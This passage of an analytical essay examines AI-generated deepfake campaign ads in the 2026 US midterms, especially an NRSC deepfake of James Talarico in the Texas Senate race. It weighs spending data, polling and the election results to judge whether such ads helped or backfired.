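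Zach Dembo, a Democrat running for a US House seat in Kentucky, was in a much weaker position, because a voter who first saw him in a deepfake ad had no impression of the real Dembo to compare it with. *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true* (Solender, 2026) describes an ad containing several deepfakes of him, including one that stares into the camera. A group backed by MAGA Inc., Trump's political fund, paid for the ad. Dembo said he had expected his opponents to lie about his record but not about how he looked.

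Flugrath half concedes this when he writes that misrepresentation works if voters never see "the true candidate in action", which is the case for most people on a ballot. Brady Smith, a Republican strategist, said in the Reuters story carried by The Express Tribune that AI was already cheap enough for local groups and candidates for lower offices to use. In those races, a fake may be the longest look many voters get at a candidate. Public Citizen's approach has more to offer such candidates, provided that a rule survives in court.

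Well-known Democrats treated the two approaches as compatible. Jon Ossoff, who could easily get public attention as a sitting senator, still told C-SPAN that a deepfake of him having beauty treatments "should come down immediately", Solender reported. Talarico reminded NBC that as a legislator he had tried to ban such videos.

### What the parties did next

Flugrath predicted that Republicans would only hurt themselves if they kept making these videos, but they made many more. The Wesleyan Media Project, an academic group that tracks political advertising, found less than $50,000 of spending on AI ads in the 2024 elections. By May 2026 it had identified 33 AI ads costing about $20 million, and by early September 164 costing just under $80 million, according to its *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026). By October 11 the count was 220 ads costing more than $137 million.

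Republican campaigns and groups paid for 81% of those 220 ads and accounted for 88% of the spending, according to *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026). Democrats paid for 12% of the ads, according to *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (Greenwood, 2026), and independents and issue groups paid for the rest. After the election, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) cited a later total from the journalism institute Poynter, in which 90% of the ads came from groups on the Republican side.

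These totals cover far more than deepfakes because they include any ad with an AI-made part, even a stock shot of a handshake. Nearly half of the ads showed AI versions of real politicians, according to a summary of New York Times reporting in Raw Story's *GOP goes wild on deep fake campaign ads* (2026). The sums were also small compared with overall campaign spending. Advertisers spent about $463 million on Senate races in the two weeks to October 11 alone.

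The party split is probably real, but its exact size is uncertain. Wesleyan Media Project researchers found the ads through AI disclaimers, news reports and their coders' suspicions, and they say they certainly missed some. A deepfake of an opponent attracts news coverage, while a generated background in a positive ad may pass unnoticed. If Democrats mostly used AI in less noticeable ways, the count would understate their share.

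Democratic strategists gave several reasons for avoiding synthetic video, only some of which resemble Flugrath's. Shuham (2026) interviewed strategists for the Washington Post article *AI ad mocks Talarico as Bible-defacing radical. Dems bet it will backfire*. They thought that voters' concerns about the cost of living, corporate power and authenticity outweighed any edge from synthetic video. Valentina Perez of the Democratic ad firm GMMB said the firm asks clients whether obvious AI would undercut their message. The National Democratic Training Committee, which trains candidates and whose course more than 1,000 people have taken, advises against fake videos of opponents, saying they undermine "democratic discourse and voter trust".

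Others focused more on AI than on honesty. Karthik Ganapathy, who co-founded a Democratic group that wants limits on AI, told Shuham that many Americans feel they are "on the losing side" of the technology. Travis Ridout, a co-director of the Wesleyan project, said Democrats would risk hypocrisy by using a tool they say the government should regulate. Axios had reported in April that many Democratic operatives were worried about privacy and their own jobs. A party with those worries would have avoided AI ads even if Flugrath was wrong about authenticity.

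Democrats were also less strict when voters couldn't see the AI. Shuham found that about 200 campaigns used a progressive group's tool to track and improve the information voters get from chatbots about candidates, and others used AI to draft fundraising emails. The fundraising firm Authentic used AI to simulate small donors and test its appeals on them, but gave up when the simulated donors' responses relied on stereotypes. There were some exceptions for AI that voters could see, too. Caldwell (2026), in *Campaigns Make Use of AI in Attacks*, described a largely AI-generated video in which Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman from New Jersey, fights Trump in a boxing ring.

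Republicans did not take their heavy losses in November as a reason to stop using AI in ads. Their strategists told NPR that campaigns were still learning how to use it and had much left to try (Javaid, 2026, *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*).

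## What voters made of it: online sympathy, polls and the November result

How voters reacted to the ad is mostly unknown. No published poll of Texans appears to have covered it, and if the NRSC tested it on voters, the committee has not released the results. The indirect evidence is that online commenters took Talarico's side, voters in polls strongly disliked the sort of fabrication the ad contained, and Talarico won the seat by 12 points. This evidence is consistent with the ad having backfired, by helping Talarico or hurting the NRSC, but also with it having cost him a few votes or made no difference.

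### Sympathy online

The evidence that the ad won Talarico sympathy online consists of scattered comments. One typical discussion began on a technology forum on March 15, under a copy of Dale's article. None of the 18 comments defended the ad, and the most popular was that it was always Republicans who did this. Another commenter thought "God is non-binary" was a great statement and said Talarico should stand by it and "needs to stop apologizing". Someone else hoped the news coverage would repeat the success of the Colbert interview.

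The commenters had just read an article explaining that the video was fake, unlike voters who came across it in a feed. Their comments show what some readers think of the NRSC once they know what it did. Most also complained about Republicans or about deepfakes in general, which doesn't show that they had come to like Talarico more.

Even a much longer thread could not show a shift among Texas voters. People choose whether to comment, and those who do usually feel strongly, so the thread would miss a Texas swing voter who winced at the ad and scrolled on. Nothing in the discussion indicates that any of the commenters could vote in Texas. Several sound like existing Talarico supporters, since only someone who likes the line about God would urge him to stop apologizing for it.

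Likes are not a reliable measure of what voters think. When the NRSC posted its Schumer deepfake in October 2025, the top comment, a complaint about the use of AI, had more than ten times as many likes as the video by early afternoon, according to The Daily Beast. But Navigator Research found no shift over those weeks in whom voters blamed for the shutdown, so the criticism on X was not visible in public opinion.

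Donations would be somewhat firmer evidence, because they cost money. They surged after the Colbert interview, but Ennis mentioned no such surge in statements about the ad. Even a surge would have shown enthusiasm among Democrats more than any change of mind in Texas, because people across the country can give to a Texas Senate candidate.

### What voters said about AI in campaigns

Pollsters choose their respondents, so polls avoid the worst problem with online comments, which is that commenters select themselves. But the polls on AI in campaigns asked about the practice in general, not this ad.

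In a March 2026 poll by NPR, PBS and Marist, 85% of Americans thought AI-generated political content was likely to spread misleading information during the midterm season, as Gettysburg Connection reported. This is a forecast about the election as a whole, and someone could make it while still feeling confident of not being misled personally. The result also doesn't show how people would respond. Some might punish a campaign that posted a deepfake, while others might decide that every campaign does it.

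The AAPC Foundation, the consultants' nonprofit behind the disclaimer experiment, surveyed 1,568 likely voters about a practice closer to the one in the ad. Shuham reported in October that about nine in ten called "using AI to create a video of an opponent saying something they never said" "completely unacceptable", whether or not the video disclosed the AI. By that standard, the NRSC's label did not make its ad acceptable. Voters also seem stricter than the consultants who make the ads, most of whom accepted AI-generated ads in general as long as the campaign disclosed the AI.

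The wording of the survey question matters for judging the ad. Talarico plainly never said "So true, so true," but it is less clear whether the posts count as words he never said, because he wrote them. Voters might have objected much less if asked about using AI to have an opponent read out his own old posts. They could also condemn the added remarks only if they knew the committee had invented them.

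People who disapprove of deepfakes in a poll may still vote for a candidate who uses them, and the Texas result gives a rough idea of how many might have done so. Paxton approved the "King James" deepfake on camera and still won 43% of the vote. If Texas voters held the same views as the people in the AAPC Foundation's survey, about 90% of them found such videos completely unacceptable. Even if the other 10% all voted for Paxton, at least 33 of his 43 points, or about three-quarters of his support, would have come from voters who objected to this kind of video.

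Some Texas Republicans never saw "King James", and others may have thought it was a fair joke about things Talarico had really said, which widens the gap between disapproval and votes. A candidate loses a vote over a video like this only if the voter sees it, recognizes it as the kind of thing they object to, blames the candidate, and cares about it more than anything else in the race. Most Texas Republicans evidently did not meet all four conditions.

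### Warnings of a backlash

Several observers nevertheless expected AI ads to hurt those who made them. An April Axios story described Republicans "betting big" on the technology, but also reported operatives' warnings that deceptive ads could backfire. In June, FiftyPlusOne cited growing evidence of the same risk. It noted that Andrew Cuomo was widely criticized for his AI ads about Zohran Mamdani in New York's 2025 mayoral race, which Cuomo lost.

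*Campaigns spent millions on AI in election advertising* (Amos, 2026) also gives examples that are less discouraging for campaigns. AI videos helped make Spencer Pratt, a candidate for mayor of Los Angeles, much better known. Fans made many of them, and Pratt shared them. One showed Pratt as Batman, and another showed Steve Hilton, who was running for governor of California, as a gladiator. Neither man won, but these videos were obvious fantasies with the candidate as the hero, so they are a poor guide to the effect of a realistic fake of an opponent.

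*Human-Made Ads Still Perform Better Than AI Spots, Study Finds* (Greenwood, 2026) also reported on research in which consumers were more likely to favour human-made advertisements. That is a concern for a company that wants people to like its product, but an attack ad can succeed even with people who find it distasteful, as long as they think less of the target afterwards, as happened with the fake Nancy Pelosi in the Amsterdam experiment.

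Kreps told Axios in September that voters "want authenticity, not AI-generated slop", and that an attacker might do better to use an opponent's quotes without embellishment. She was talking about "King James", but her advice applies at least as well to the NRSC's ad, because the committee had complete posts to quote and didn't need invented lines to make them controversial. The committee risked less, however, because it was not on the ballot.

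Texas offers a precedent for her view. Birenbaum compared the attacks on Talarico with those on Beto O'Rourke, the Democratic candidate for governor in 2022, who had once promised, "Hell yes, we're going to take your AR-15." The quote remained a problem for O'Rourke's campaign, with no AI involved. But he had said it on camera at a debate. Without AI, the committee would have had to show most of Talarico's posts as on-screen text, which it may have thought too dull to hold anyone's attention. The persuasion experiments give conflicting evidence on whether text would have worked as well.

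By the autumn it had also become hard to separate a backlash against deepfakes from a backlash against AI. Axios noted that "King James" appeared amid increasingly visible fights over data centers. Talarico made the connection himself in an ad that, according to Shuham, included the line "Made by humans, not AI" and accused Paxton of "selling off Texas" for the construction of data centers. A Texan who turned against Paxton over a data center would be part of an AI backlash, but that wouldn't show that voters objected to the March deepfake.

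### What the Texas polls could detect

*James Talarico leads Ken Paxton in early Texas Senate returns* (Birenbaum and Guo, 2026) reports that Talarico held a narrow lead in the polling average for months before the election. The ad clearly didn't ruin his campaign, but a steady lead can't show whether he would have been slightly further ahead without it.

Comparing polls from just before and just after March 11 would not isolate the deepfake's effect either. Talarico had won his primary only eight days earlier, which brought him a burst of good and bad attention. Republicans also began spreading the same posts at that time, so polls could not separate any damage from the posts from any damage from the deepfake. The Republican nominee was not known until the May 26 runoff, so pollsters had to ask about Talarico against Cornyn and against Paxton separately, and earlier polls had found Paxton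 the weaker of the two.

Even on generous assumptions, the ad would have reduced Talarico's lead by only half a point. The Schumer deepfake had about 500,000 views on its first day. If the Talarico ad reached that many people who went on to vote in Texas, and 5% of them switched from Talarico to the Republican, that would be 25,000 people, or a quarter of one percent of the 9.9 million who voted. The lead would shrink by twice that share because each switch takes a vote from one side and gives it to the other.

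In a poll of 1,000 people, the margin of error on a candidate's lead is about six points. For the change in that lead between two such polls, it is about eight and a half. To reliably detect a half-point change, whether the deepfake worked or backfired, a pollster would need more than a quarter of a million respondents in each poll.

Talarico led narrowly in the polls before election day and won by 12 points. That polling error is a bigger problem than random sampling error, because it is far larger than any plausible effect of one online video.

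An experiment would avoid most of this. A campaign can show an ad to one random group of voters and something unrelated to another, then compare their answers. Campaigns often run such tests privately, and the source who told Dale that AI was "consistently effective" may have been referring to their results, or may have been boasting. Axios reported in April that Republican strategists were also using AI to simulate voters' attitudes quickly. That is cheaper than asking real people, but simulated Texans' responses to the deepfake would be very weak evidence about the election.

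### The November result

Talarico won with 5,447,080 votes to Paxton's 4,250,704, or 55.09% to 42.99%. To defeat him, the ad would have had to turn about 600,000 of his voters into Paxton voters. His victory also shows that he could win in Texas in 2026 despite the posts, which Republicans had publicized in many forms for eight months.

The result can't show whether the ad slightly helped or hurt him, because he might have won by 13 points without it, or by 11.

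The other Texas races are the best available guide to what drove the result. The Texas Tribune's *Democrats stun in Texas 2026 midterm elections* (2026) reported that several Democrats won statewide that night, the first to do so since 1994. The party took every statewide office on the ballot from the Republicans. The table shows the final shares in five of those contests and the combined vote for the US House.

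| Race | Democrat | Republican | Margin in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Senate | Talarico, 55.09% | Paxton, 42.99% | 12.10 |
| Governor | Gina Hinojosa, 52.82% | Greg Abbott, 45.69% | 7.13 |
| Attorney general | Nathan Johnson, 52.38% | Mayes Middleton, 45.93% | 6.45 |
| Lieutenant governor | Vikki Goodwin, 51.73% | Dan Patrick, 45.63% | 6.10 |
| Comptroller | Sarah Eckhardt, 51.30% | Don Huffines, 46.15% | 5.15 |
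| US House, all 38 districts | 52.62% | 46.94% | 5.68 |

A typical Democrat in Texas won by about six points, so the good year for Democrats is enough to explain roughly half of Talarico's margin. Democrats also did well nationally, winning both the House and the Senate. In the spring, a Reuters story carried by The Express Tribune had given them a better chance of winning the House than the Senate.

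That leaves about another six points by which Talarico did better than his party. The vote totals suggest a simpler explanation for this gap than the ad backfiring. Paxton received 275,000 fewer votes than Abbott, so at least that many Texans voted for the Republican governor but not for the Republican Senate candidate. Paxton also got at least 235,000 fewer votes than each of the other three Republicans in the table. Someone who believes the ad backfired could still point to the gap, since Talarico was the Democrat whom Republicans had most conspicuously faked.

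The Republican-controlled Texas House impeached Paxton in 2023, though the state Senate acquitted him, and his legal troubles had been in the news for years. Many Republicans had backed Cornyn because polls suggested that Paxton would be the weaker candidate in November. Those doubts existed before the NRSC posted its ad, so they can explain why he ran behind the rest of his party even if the ad didn't backfire.

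Paxton's weakness may not account for the whole gap. Talarico also received 214,000 more votes than Hinojosa, the next most successful Democrat in the table, and part of that lead may reflect his own appeal to voters who usually choose Republicans. Sympathy over the deepfakes may also have contributed. The totals don't distinguish voters who admired Talarico's sermons from those who disliked Paxton, and either group could have voted for him without knowing about the ad.

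Patrick had posted AI videos of Goodwin, so her race is a small test of whether AI attacks win sympathy votes. If voters reliably rallied to the victims of such videos, she might have outperformed other Democrats as Talarico did. Her margin was ordinary, slightly smaller than Johnson's and slightly larger than Eckhardt's. This doesn't support the idea that such attacks backfire, but the evidence is thin because Patrick's campaign soon took the videos down and each candidate faced a different opponent.

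Even if AI did affect the Senate race, the March ad, an 85-second video posted online, probably had little to do with it. Citizens for Sanity's singing deepfake and Paxton's "King James" came closer to the vote and were promoted more heavily. The March ad was also a very small part of what was, according to Birenbaum and Guo, the most expensive nonpresidential race on record. Talarico raised more than $146 million, while outside groups backed by Elon Musk supported Paxton with more than $200 million.

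The May runoff shows how easily an election result could be misread as a reaction to the deepfake. The NRSC supported Cornyn, who lost to Paxton by 36% to 64% in the first vote after it posted the ad. The deepfake is an unlikely explanation for that loss, because Trump had endorsed Paxton a week earlier. The same mistake would be less obvious with the November result.

The national results are not much more help in judging whether AI ads worked. Republicans ran most of the ads and lost both houses of Congress, but they were also unpopular that year, so the seat counts can't isolate the ads' effect. After the election, NPR ran a headline saying that AI-generated political ads "didn't sway voters". The Republicans' defeat doesn't prove this, nor does Talarico's victory prove that the ad won him votes.
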